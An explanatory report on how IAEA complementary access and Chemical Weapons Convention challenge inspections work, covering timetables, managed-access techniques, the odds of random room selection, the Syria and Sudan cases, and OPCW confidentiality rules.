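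The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and conduct of complementary access* sets out how a visit works at civilian sites under the Commerce Department's authority. A US government host team must be present throughout. The company may begin with a briefing of up to an hour on safety rules and the site's layout. After consulting the company, the host team leader agrees which areas the inspectors may look at, and the team can cover equipment or remove papers. If these measures prevent the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to offer another way. Inspectors need the team's consent to take away any document, photograph or sample.

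Certain records are normally outside the visit:

- financial data, other than production data
- sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
- pricing, personnel and patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace health rules
- research data, unless the company has reported them under the protocol

The exceptions for production and shipments matter because those figures can show whether a factory made more centrifuge parts than it declared. The host team leader can also open the other records if the inspectors need them for the purpose of the visit.

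The President must decide to permit environmental sampling, the method that detected uranium particles in Iran, before the IAEA can use it at an American company. The Commerce Department will not seek access for such sampling until he has told Congress of that decision.

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows owners to refuse inspectors entry "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for an administrative search warrant, normally without the owner taking part. It must show either probable cause to believe that the declaration is wrong or incomplete, or that it selected the place under a reasonable plan with neutral criteria, in which case the owner need not be under suspicion. If the protocol requires access at two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent that the Fourth Amendment's limits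 on searches permit. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised visit risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day.

Other countries outside the comprehensive system give the IAEA less access. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' October 2024 survey, *Additional Protocol*, the Russian and Chinese protocols provide information but no physical access to facilities, and India's has no complementary access. The British and French protocols have no national security exclusion but apply only to activities linked to States without nuclear weapons.

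### How many States, and how many visits

Of the 144 States with an Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center's survey lists eight States with significant nuclear activities that had not begun negotiating a protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela. Some governments consider comprehensive safeguards sufficient. Egypt has refused to accept more obligations until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the region agrees to ban nuclear weapons. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

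Complementary access is only one part of the IAEA's fieldwork. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports a total of nearly 3,000 verification visits across 191 States in 2025, an average of about 16 per State. The total does not separate complementary access from routine inspections and other visits.

### Does the protocol reach military sites?

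Kerr and Nikitin write that both the comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol permit the IAEA to visit military facilities to carry out its safeguards work. Iran's leaders have disagreed. In 2015 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled out inspections of military sites, and the issue became acute that year over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran.

A State that wants to keep inspectors off its bases can make a legal argument. Comprehensive safeguards cover nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban military work in general. The Additional Protocol does not mention military sites. It allows alternatives at undeclared places when a State is unable to give access, and a government could argue that its defence laws make it unable.

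The wording and the negotiating history favour Kerr and Nikitin's view that military sites are not completely exempt. The IAEA may name "any location" for environmental sampling, with no exception for military ones. The negotiators considered including national security as a reason for managed access but left it out, so it would be odd to infer that they meant to exempt military sites completely. The United States also thought it necessary to write an explicit exclusion for its own sites. If bases were exempt, a state violating its obligations could hide an enrichment plant on one.

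Even when the IAEA has a right to enter a base, its right to search it is limited. The IAEA must have a question about the State's declaration, and if the State never declared the place, inspectors start with environmental samples. They may look around only if the results leave the question open, and the State can still request managed access. A government can therefore admit inspectors to a missile factory without showing them its missiles, as long as they can take the samples they need.

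## How does a chemical weapons challenge inspection work, hour by hour?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member State can request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another, including its military bases, even an army depot it never declared. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reprints Article IX, which creates this right. Its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reprints Part X of the Verification Annex, which sets the timetable and the rules on access.

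### Who can ask, and who can stop it

Only a member State, not the OPCW's staff, can start a challenge inspection. The State sends its request to the Director-General, who heads the staff, and to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member States that oversees the organisation. The request must name the State to be inspected and the point of entry, which is usually an international airport. It must also give the size and type of the site, the provision of the Convention that the host may have broken, and the information behind the suspicion.

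The requesting State may withhold the exact location at first, as long as the Director-General can give it to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Director-General checks that the request is complete but does not judge whether the suspicion is convincing.

The Council can stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. It has 12 hours to decide, and preparations continue in the meantime. Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all 41 members, which means 31 votes. Neither the requesting State nor the host may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against blocking it, abstain or stay away.

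After the inspection, the Council also considers whether the requesting State abused its right to call for one. If it finds abuse, it examines whether that State should pay some of the cost.

### The timetable

Most deadlines in Part X run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry. The table applies them to an imaginary, undeclared army depot where a neighbouring State suspects that soldiers are filling artillery shells with sarin. In this example, the host uses all the time the rules allow.

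| Hours after arrival | What the rules require | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 before | The Director-General sends the host the request and the location | Monday, 06:00 |
| 0 | The inspectors arrive and tell the host their mandate | Monday, 18:00 |
| 12 | The host must have begun recording vehicles that leave the site | Tuesday, 06:00 |
| 24 | The host must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed an alternative | Tuesday, 18:00 |
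| 36 | The host must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they begin monitoring the exits | Wednesday, 06:00 |
| 108 | Talks on the perimeter have ended, and the host must have given access inside it | Saturday, 06:00 |
| 192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after access began, unless the host agrees to extend it | The following Tuesday, 18:00 |

The host can take the full 108 hours only at an undeclared site. At a declared chemical plant, it must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours, so they could be inside within 27 hours. The limit for the suspicious depot is four times as long because nobody has agreed its boundaries in advance.

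### Arguing over the perimeter

The neighbouring State draws its requested perimeter around the depot's fence. The line must run at least 10 metres outside the fence and any buildings and may not cut through an existing security barrier. The host objects and proposes a wider line that also encloses a lorry park and some woodland.

Under Part X, any alternative perimeter the host proposes must contain the whole of the requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes Greengarden, in which the imagined host proposes a "much narrower" perimeter to limit the search, which this rule would not allow.

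A wider perimeter still helps a host with something to hide. Until the inspectors get inside, they may work only in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter, where they can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. If the band is further from the suspected building, those samples are less likely to contain traces from it. Greengarden cites a warning by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker that a larger site also offers more places to hide evidence. To limit this tactic, under the rules the alternative perimeter should stay close to the original, for example by running a short, uniform distance outside it.

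If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the perimeter, the host's line becomes final. The host must still provide access within the requested perimeter, so the suspected building remains open to inspection.

### What could leave the depot

The host learns the location at 06:00 on Monday but does not have to record departing vehicles until 06:00 on Tuesday. A lorry could leave during those 24 hours without appearing in any log. The host may then keep the log itself for up to another day, using traffic records, photographs or video. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter at 06:00 on Wednesday.

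They can then inspect departing vehicles, although the host may limit what they see inside. They may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. Greengarden argues that exit monitoring would have prevented Syria from moving weapons out undetected. That is too optimistic, because Syria could have moved them during the first 24 hours. But removing shells is easier than removing every trace of sarin from the room where soldiers filled them, so a hurried clearance could still leave evidence for the inspectors to sample.

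### What the host must show

Before the inspectors go in, the host briefs them on the site, and they draw up a plan listing the buildings they want to enter. Under Part X, the two sides negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each place and what they may do there. The depot also has a workshop where engineers repair a secret radar. The host can cover the radar, for example, but must then make every reasonable effort to show that nothing under the cover relates to the alleged sarin. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

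The presence of a secret radar, for example, may justify the cover, but giving that reason does not complete the host's obligation. Inspectors must use only the methods they need to clarify the suspicion, starting with the least intrusive wherever possible. They have 84 hours to search the whole depot, so being patient at one building leaves less time for the others.

Part X also recognises constitutional limits on searches and seizures and constitutional protections for property. A government might need a judge's warrant to enter a private factory, as the American rules on IAEA visits illustrate. The host must still allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits, and if a judge refuses the warrant, it must still clear up the suspicion by other means. Part X also allows protective measures for national security, a reason that the Additional Protocol's negotiators declined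 to include in their list. A host may not use constitutional limits or national security to conceal a violation.

Nobody at the depot can settle a disagreement over whether the host has done enough. In their report, the inspectors must describe the access and cooperation they received, and the Council reviews the report. The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters and show the host a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. The host can ask the OPCW to keep secrets unrelated to chemical weapons out of the version that goes to other governments.

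### The requesting State's observer

No citizen of the requesting State or the host may serve on the inspection team. The requesting State may instead send an observer, who can be its own citizen or someone from a third country. The host should normally accept the observer but may refuse, in which case the final report records the refusal.

The observer can stay in contact with the requesting State's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed and consider any recommendations, but they need not follow them. An observer who knows why the requesting State suspects a particular building could help the team use its 84 hours well. The host decides how much of the site the observer sees, because it has reason to worry about what else a rival's representative might notice.

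### A right that governments have left unused

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that, since the Convention took effect in 1997, no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, which is a separate procedure for examining a reported chemical attack.

The record appears to have been unchanged at the end of November 2026. Allegations that Sudan's army had used chlorine were then before the Executive Council. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, several governments had asked Sudan for an explanation under Article IX. The report does not mention a challenge inspection.

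As a less confrontational step, Article IX lets a State put such questions to another member through the Council. The member has ten days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can ask for more and have experts examine the available information. A State whose concern remains unresolved after 60 days may request a special session of all the members.

Governments disagree over whether they must try these steps first. Greengarden reports that China, Iran and Russia have argued that a State must exhaust all consultations before requesting an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty's text supports its position. Under Article IX, States should seek clarification first "whenever possible", but "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. The drafters also changed "shall make every effort" to "should". Requiring consultations would defeat the purpose of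 the 12-hour notice, because a violator would have at least ten days to prepare while it composed its reply.

The OPCW points to special missions as another alternative. Over the previous decade, members had asked it to conduct them in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. These missions help to explain why governments have not used the formal procedure, but they cannot fully replace it, because a challenge inspection is meant for a government that would rather keep inspectors out. Britain, by contrast, invited OPCW experts after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

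### The missed chance in Syria

On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a Syrian town held by rebels. The attack killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Seventy-six missiles hit one of them, a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus.

Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah instead of bombing it, since the information they used to target the site would also have let them draw a perimeter around it. OPCW inspectors had already visited the centre twice under a special Council decision. Their samples contained no chemicals from the Convention's schedules, and they saw nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. But Syria had more than five weeks' warning before the first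 visit, partly because it postponed the inspection on security grounds, and the inspectors did not enter every area. The results also could not rule out a store of chlorine, which is not on the schedules.

A challenge inspection could have looked for the place where the weapons used in the Douma attack came from. The OPCW's investigators instead examined what had happened in the town and concluded that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. Their mandate did not include identifying the attacker. After arriving in Syria, they had to wait almost a week to enter Douma because of explosives and a hostile crowd.

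One reason for governments to hesitate was that inspectors might find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former US official, warned that a fruitless OPCW investigation in Syria would give Assad's ally Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". Greengarden does not think this risk justified staying away, but it was serious at Barzah, where another clean result would have been easy to present as proof of innocence.

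Syria might also have retaliated by requesting an inspection in the United States. To reduce this risk, Greengarden proposes that several governments make a joint request, and expects the Council to block an unfounded request in return. But under the same voting rule that would have protected the American request, Washington would have needed 31 votes to stop a retaliatory inspection, and countries friendly to Syria could have let it proceed by abstaining.

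A request can also expose secret intelligence. In 2000, the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never requested an inspection. Tucker suggested it may not have wanted to reveal its sources. Greengarden thinks this was less of a problem in Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos. Those videos could support the claim that an attack had taken place, but they could not show what was inside a research centre elsewhere in the country.

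The fear of a politically damaging failure fits Syria best of these explanations. The allies were willing to name Barzah publicly and attack it, so secrecy about the target cannot explain their choice. Syria might also have kept the inspectors out, as Greengarden acknowledges. That would have broken the Convention, but enforcing it would have required agreement among governments already divided over the war.

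### Inspections with the new Syrian government

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began helping the OPCW find out what his government had hidden. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the UN official Adedeji Ebo tells the Council that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the old programme. OPCW staff planned to visit all of them and had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025.

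In May 2026, a search found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, at sites Assad had never declared. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the Syrian authorities backed the search. The destruction of 42 aerial bombs later that year was the first such work in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

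These discoveries do not show that an inspection at Barzah in 2018 would have found a weapon. Each challenge inspection covers one requested site, so inspecting more than 100 suspected locations would have taken many requests and a great deal of intelligence. A cooperative government can open its sites one after another and help inspectors decide where to look next.

Sudan is closer to the situation the drafters designed the procedure for. The Washington Post, citing leaked videos, documents and messages, reported that the authorities had built a secret chlorine stockpile and tested chlorine bombs. Such evidence could support a challenge request without exposing a government's spies. Sudan's delegation told the OPCW conference in November 2026 that a national committee had begun checking the allegations, according to SUNA's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical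 Weapons Convention* (2026). In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government had already urged Sudan to publish its findings.

Sudan also sits on the Council that is examining its case. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that Sudan will lose that seat in May 2027. Until then, the seat would not help Sudan block a challenge inspection, because a host cannot vote on its own case. The war that began in 2023 is a more practical obstacle, since inspectors would need safe passage to any site that another government named.

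### Could the OPCW send a team?

A challenge inspection request made at the end of 2026 would have reached an organisation that was running out of money. Deutsch reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget and might have to stop destroying munitions in Syria. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said she had ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

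Article IX requires the Director-General to send inspectors even if the budget is short. But Part X lets a government ask, before it requests an inspection, whether the secretariat can act immediately. If it cannot, the Director-General must say when it is likely to be ready. A financial crisis could therefore delay an inspection before anyone formally requests it, and a violator could learn of the crisis from the news.

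According to the OPCW, 51 of its 193 member States had not designated a point of entry by the end of May 2025, although a challenge request must name one. Twenty had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. The organisation also wanted more agreements for aircraft at short notice. Any of these gaps could delay an inspection, which depends on surprise.

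### Can an unused right deter violations?

According to Greengarden, the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations only if governments show they are willing to carry it out. Otherwise, a State planning to hide chemical weapons can reasonably expect its rivals only to complain and ask questions.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still constrain a violator even if no inspector ever arrives. A violator cannot know that its next suspicious activity will go unchallenged, and stopping a request would take 31 votes in the Council. It may have to keep its weapons in small, movable quantities or avoid using a convenient factory, which would make a secret programme slower and more expensive. The threat might also persuade some governments not to start a programme, in which case there would be nothing to inspect.

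The record does not show whether the absence of requests reflects successful deterrence or governments' reluctance to act, but it does give a rough guide to how often a violator might expect one. If requests came at random at a constant average rate of one every nine years, there would have been about a 95 per cent chance of at least one between 1997 and mid-2025. None came, so the true average rate is probably lower. Spread evenly over 193 members, one request every nine years would give each State a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,700. A State under serious suspicion would face a higher risk than average, but Syria was under very serious suspicion and received no request.

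Syria is strong evidence against relying only on the threat of a challenge inspection. It joined the Convention in 2013, but Assad kept undeclared weapons and continued to use chemicals against his own population. The threat may have restrained other governments, whose decisions left no public trace.

The first challenge inspection would give other violators reason to worry if inspectors reached the site quickly and found evidence, but it could make the threat of inspection less credible if the host delayed them, removed the evidence and then advertised the clean result. A government considering a request therefore needs good enough information to choose the right building and enough support to respond if the host refuses to open it.

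## Which techniques hide a secret without hiding a violation?

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lists steps a host may take to protect its secrets once inspectors are inside a site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis, ask inspectors to pick a sample of rooms and, in exceptional cases, admit inspectors individually. The list is open-ended. Much of its wording matches the advice in *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), which drew on six British practice inspections. Cooper was then technical adviser to Britain's negotiators.

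### Papers, computers and covers

A host can lock sensitive papers in a safe before inspectors enter an office. This hides plans, prices and staff names but leaves the pipes and reaction vessels in view, so the inspectors can still judge what the building is equipped to make. But a cheating host would lock up the incriminating papers too. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, who wanted inspection teams to include people able to audit log books, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices. These records can show that a plant has bought far more of an ingredient than its declared products need. The host could cover the prices on an invoice but would need to leave the quantities visible.

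Logging off a control-room computer hides the temperatures and timings that may give a company its commercial advantage. Inspectors can still examine the machinery, but they can't see the record of what it has made. A cheat could therefore hide a violation by keeping the incriminating records only on computers. According to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its inspectors could search a hard disk only as far as their skills allowed. A printout from the host would help if they could check it against an outside document, such as a supplier's invoice.

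A cover hides an object's details but usually not its size. Greco (1991) explains in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that earlier arms treaties relied on this. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a host refuse access to containers less than two metres long, wide or high, because a tank would not fit inside. Under the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the host had to show that a covered object was not a banned item, for example by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it.

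Size is a weaker guide for chemical weapons. An artillery shell is much smaller than a tank, and a flask could hold proof that a laboratory has made nerve agent. The hosts in the British trials argued that every object they covered was too small to contain anything relevant to the ban. That is a good argument if the inspectors are looking for a stockpile of bombs, but a cover the size of a desk could conceal the flask.

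Cooper also recommends careful control of conversation, which hosts tend to overlook. An engineer who chats about a covered machine can reveal what the cover hides. A host hiding a violation could go further and remove the people who might talk. In an imaginary inspection that the workshop experts discussed, the host sent every worker home and left only the site manager. The host said this would give the inspectors greater access, but the inspectors could not question the workers and had to wait while officials looked for keys.

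### An analyser that reports only listed chemicals

OPCW inspectors can bring a small laboratory whose main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends a vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, where different compounds travel at different speeds and come out at different times. The spectrometer breaks each compound into electrically charged fragments and records their masses. To identify the compound, a computer compares the resulting pattern, or spectrum, with a library of known compounds.

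Without restrictions, the chemist could see the spectrum of every chemical in the sample, including a company's secret ingredient. The Convention lets the host limit the analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. The breakdown products matter because an agent such as sarin decays, and a wipe taken weeks later may contain nothing else of it. "Blinding" software enforces the limit by withholding results that do not match the agreed library. If a sample contains a solvent, a secret catalyst and a sarin residue, the screen shows only the residue. If the residue is absent, the screen shows no match.

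Tucker describes five levels of blinding. At the strictest level, the machine reports only whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical, not which one. The chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. Running a known test sample before and after could show that the machine works, but not how good the match was.

A cheat could defeat any of these levels of blinding by making a chemical weapon from a toxic agent that is not in the library. If inspectors suspect such an agent, they have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. They also cannot easily change the level on a machine, so they would need a second machine for a more detailed analysis.

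The workshop experts suggested, as an alternative to blinding, that inspectors analyse everything in front of the host. The host could then check which results the inspectors record, but the inspectors could still remember the spectra they saw. This arrangement suits a host worried about documents leaving the site better than one that wants nobody to learn its formula.

Inspectors can also take only a few samples. The OPCW's secretariat estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse five to seven during a challenge inspection: two from soil or wiped surfaces, two or three of liquids, and one or two of waste water. Even an unrestricted analyser will find nothing if the host steers the team to the wrong tank.

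### The arithmetic of random selective access

In the early British trials, inspectors had to argue for every bit of access. When they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more access. The hosts responded with random selective access, in which inspectors may enter only a fixed share of the rooms or buildings but choose which ones. The name is slightly misleading, since Part X lets inspectors choose for themselves, though a random draw has the advantage that the host cannot predict it.

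Suppose a site has 100 rooms, five contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss the first of the five rooms is 80/100. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the next is 79/99, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

so the inspectors have about a 68 per cent chance of entering at least one room with evidence. The table gives the results for other cases.

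| Rooms with evidence, out of 100 | Chance of entering at least one if inspectors choose 20 | If they choose 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.8% |

Random selection is therefore good at finding something widespread, such as a stockpile kept in many bunkers, but poor at finding a single laboratory. These figures also depend on inspectors recognising the evidence when they enter the right room. If covers and poor light make them miss it half the time, the chance of finding evidence in a single room falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

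Cooper describes a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, where the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let inspectors choose up to 20 per cent of them. Inspecting eight of forty zones would miss evidence in a single zone four times out of five, so Cooper goes too far in concluding that this free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. The hosts divided some very sensitive zones into sub-zones and offered only a share of those. If that share were also 20 per cent, the chance of finding a single item there would fall to 4 per cent.

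A cheat still has to hide evidence without knowing which rooms inspectors will choose. A one-in-five risk of exposure may deter some governments, and five independent inspections would raise that risk to 67 per cent. But governments have not used challenge inspections, so a cheat has little reason to expect five.

All these calculations assume that the evidence stays where it is. Suppose instead that the inspectors name and search one room at a time, and the host can move things freely between searches. The inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of finding a single item in the first room. If they miss it, the host can move it into the room they have just searched, so their overall chance stays at 1 per cent instead of rising to 20 per cent. With evidence in five rooms, their chance is 5 per cent instead of 68 per cent. If the host learns all 20 choices in advance and can clear those rooms, the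 inspectors have no chance of finding the items, although traces might remain.

Inspectors should secure the exits before they say which rooms they want to inspect. In a trial at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the British hosts asked inspectors to wait while staff covered sensitive features in the chosen bunkers. The trial included checks on everyone who went in or out, to show that the staff were not removing evidence. Experts at a workshop also wanted small groups of inspectors to watch the buildings that the team planned to search later.

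Watching the whole site is harder. In a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large lorries carrying drums. Someone hiding a violation could have driven documents or a flask out in a private car, which inspectors have no right to search.

If inspectors choose 20 of 100 rooms at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of entering any given room, whether it contains one of the host's legitimate secrets, such as a radar, or a violation, such as sarin. They can also use the rooms they enter to estimate what the others contain. If four of ten randomly chosen bunkers hold nuclear weapons, about 40 per cent of all the bunkers probably do.

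Random selection still favours verification when a violation is easier to recognise than the secret. One shell filled with sarin proves a violation, whereas inspectors may need to see many rooms of a weapons factory to work out how it operates. According to Cooper, the limit on zones and the covers together kept inspectors at the component site from working out the building's purpose or the types and quantities of material in it, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist. If a secret is obvious at a glance, the host also needs to cover it.

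Opening only a random sample of rooms works best, Tucker writes, when the rooms look alike from outside and serve the same basic purpose, as a row of storage bunkers does. The imaginary host in the workshop used this method badly. It let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by room number, and all five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The host refused because the area had not been selected in the draw. Several of the experts thought the inspectors should have been allowed to walk through the building with every door open before choosing five rooms to search in detail. The host would have given up some secrecy, but the inspectors could have used what they noticed to choose the rooms.

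### Sending in one inspector, or offering other evidence

At a pilot plant, where a company tests a new process on a small scale, the host may ask the team to wait at the door while one inspector walks through. One witness is less likely than ten to reveal the process to the company's rivals, and can still look for weapons or for equipment that does not fit the host's explanation. Part X does not specify who chooses the inspector. The team should insist on choosing, because a cheating host would prefer someone who knows little about chemical production, and the inspector's expertise matters more than the number of people who enter. Even a well-qualified inspector has no colleague to confirm what was there if the host later disputes it.

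Sometimes the host can answer inspectors' question without opening the room or the object. Cooper suggests using X-rays, ultrasound and neutron analysis to find out what a munition contains. Ultrasound can help distinguish a liquid filling from a solid one, while neutrons make the contents give off gamma rays that identify elements such as phosphorus, which is present in nerve agents such as sarin. Inspectors at the air force station did not yet have portable equipment of this kind. Cooper thinks that with it, the hosts could easily have shown that the weapons' payloads were not chemical. But an X-ray image could also reveal a nuclear weapon's design, so the host might insist on an information barrier that shows inspectors only an agreed answer.

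One lesson from the British trials was to use paperwork that domestic law already requires, such as safety and environmental files, as evidence. These files are more convincing if the host submitted them to a regulator years before anyone suspected a violation.

A cheat can abuse this option by offering samples that are less likely to reveal a violation. In the workshop's scenario, inspectors wanted samples from drums that appeared to contain chemical waste. The host refused and instead offered samples of the outflow from its waste-treatment plant, on condition that the inspectors used blinding software. The analysis found no Schedule 1 chemicals. But the plant was designed to treat waste, including waste from other factories in the area, so a clean result revealed little about the drums.

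### What the practice inspections found

A defence minister told Parliament that by November 1990 Britain had completed a two-year programme of six practice challenge inspections at government sites (Hansard, 1990). The inspections were meant to test whether a host could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, particularly at sensitive sites. Greco reports that Britain used random selective access in four trials at military facilities and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even where it stored nuclear weapons.

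Other governments ran trials too, at both chemical and military sites:

- West Germany inspected a multi-purpose plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical in February 1989, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva forum that negotiated the Convention.
- The Soviet Union reported on a trial at a military facility, which appears in the list of papers for the Conference on Disarmament (1990).
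- France chose an army ammunition depot in June 1990 that it described as not particularly sensitive, and concluded that more trials were necessary.
- Canada used a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec, partly to examine how an inspection would affect confidential business information.

Tucker ranks the opening briefings in US trials at military sites among the worst in any exercise, because the hosts tended to tell inspectors as little as possible. British hosts learned that being too helpful could also fail, because inspectors suspected the host of leading them. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard. They could easily have missed an inconsistency in the host's account even if the host had covered nothing.

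Neither Cooper nor Tucker describes a secret leaking during a trial, but one British exercise tested the risk of an observer spying. The person playing the requesting State's observer had orders to collect intelligence and a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by keeping the observer in a small room throughout the inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information. The confinement may have protected the hosts' secrets, but it also made them look guilty when they had no violation to hide.

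The British trials are better evidence that hosts can protect secrets than that inspectors can catch cheats. Cooper does not mention any trial in which the hosts hid a mock chemical weapon, so the missed violations that the arithmetic predicts had no chance to occur. Hosts also had time to prepare. Cooper advises hosts to decide before any inspection what they must hide at each site, then start with a restrictive offer and relax it until they reach that limit. If they do this too slowly, they risk the same frustration that led the British to invent random selective access.

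British and Norwegian officials later extended this work to nuclear disarmament. In a joint project (UKNI 2012), they held a managed-access exercise in Norway in June 2009 and a smaller one afterwards to study how the host's security measures affected the inspection.

### A test for any shield

A protective technique should be judged by whether it removes information relevant to the inspectors' question. One way to test this is to imagine the same room with and without the suspected violation, using the technique both times. If the inspectors would see and measure the same things in both cases, the technique hides the violation as well as the secret, and they need other evidence.

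Suppose inspectors want to know whether a depot holds artillery shells filled with sarin. The host can cover a radar with a cloth without hiding a violation if the inspectors can establish that there is no room for a shell beneath it. A cloth over a stack of crates could hide shells, unless the host lets the inspectors weigh the crates, look inside or test the contents. Blinding software does not hide a violation if its library includes sarin and its breakdown products and the inspectors can take samples where they expect to find those chemicals.

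Whether a technique hides a violation can depend on what the inspectors are looking for. If they suspect a new agent that is not on the schedules, the same software would show no match whether or not the agent was there. If they are looking for one flask instead of a stock of shells, they would need to look under the cloth covering the radar.

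## What stops inspectors from leaking what they see?

Covers and blinding software limit what inspectors learn, but a useful inspection still gives them information that the host would rather keep secret. Suppose OPCW inspectors visit a pesticide plant, copy a diagram of the production process and take a sample from one of the vessels. A rival company would pay for either, so the owner wants to know who will have access to them after the inspectors leave.

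The basic rules are in the Confidentiality Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds member States as firmly as the ban on chemical weapons does. The members set out the details in the *OPCW Policy on Confidentiality* (2017).

### From the plant to The Hague

Inspectors must give the host a copy of anything they take away that the host considers confidential, unless it agrees otherwise. If they leave a confidential diagram in a sealed container at the plant, the OPCW has no copy that could be lost, but inspectors who have read the diagram must still keep its contents secret.

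The policy counts even dust as information, because particles on a boot could reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to clean their instruments, change clothes or leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area. If equipment might carry traces, they can send it to the OPCW under a joint seal, and the host can ask to watch the staff decontaminate it.

An inspector may also notice a secret that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The rules forbid the inspector to record it or share it, even with the rest of the team. The inspector may still remember it, which is one reason hosts prefer to cover sensitive items rather than rely on promises of secrecy.

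Confidential material that reaches The Hague gets one of three labels. The host chooses the label for information it supplies. If it doesn't choose one during an inspection, inspectors must give sensitive information the highest level of protection.

| Label | Harm that a leak could do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to the Convention, a State or a company | Routine letters, general reports on verification |
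| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Facility agreements, inspection reports, unpublished facts about production |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results, process diagrams, detailed customer lists |

The pesticide maker's diagram and sample would normally be classified as Highly Protected. OPCW staff, regardless of seniority, need written authorisation based on their duties to see such material, and the OPCW records who had access and when. An employee needs a senior colleague's consent to copy the diagram, and each copy gets a number. Where possible, the files use codes instead of the plant's name.

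A sample may go to an outside laboratory, which could learn far more from it than whether it contains a nerve agent. The laboratory must therefore sign a secrecy agreement and eventually destroy or return the sample. The OPCW tracks the sample and tells the host what happened to it.

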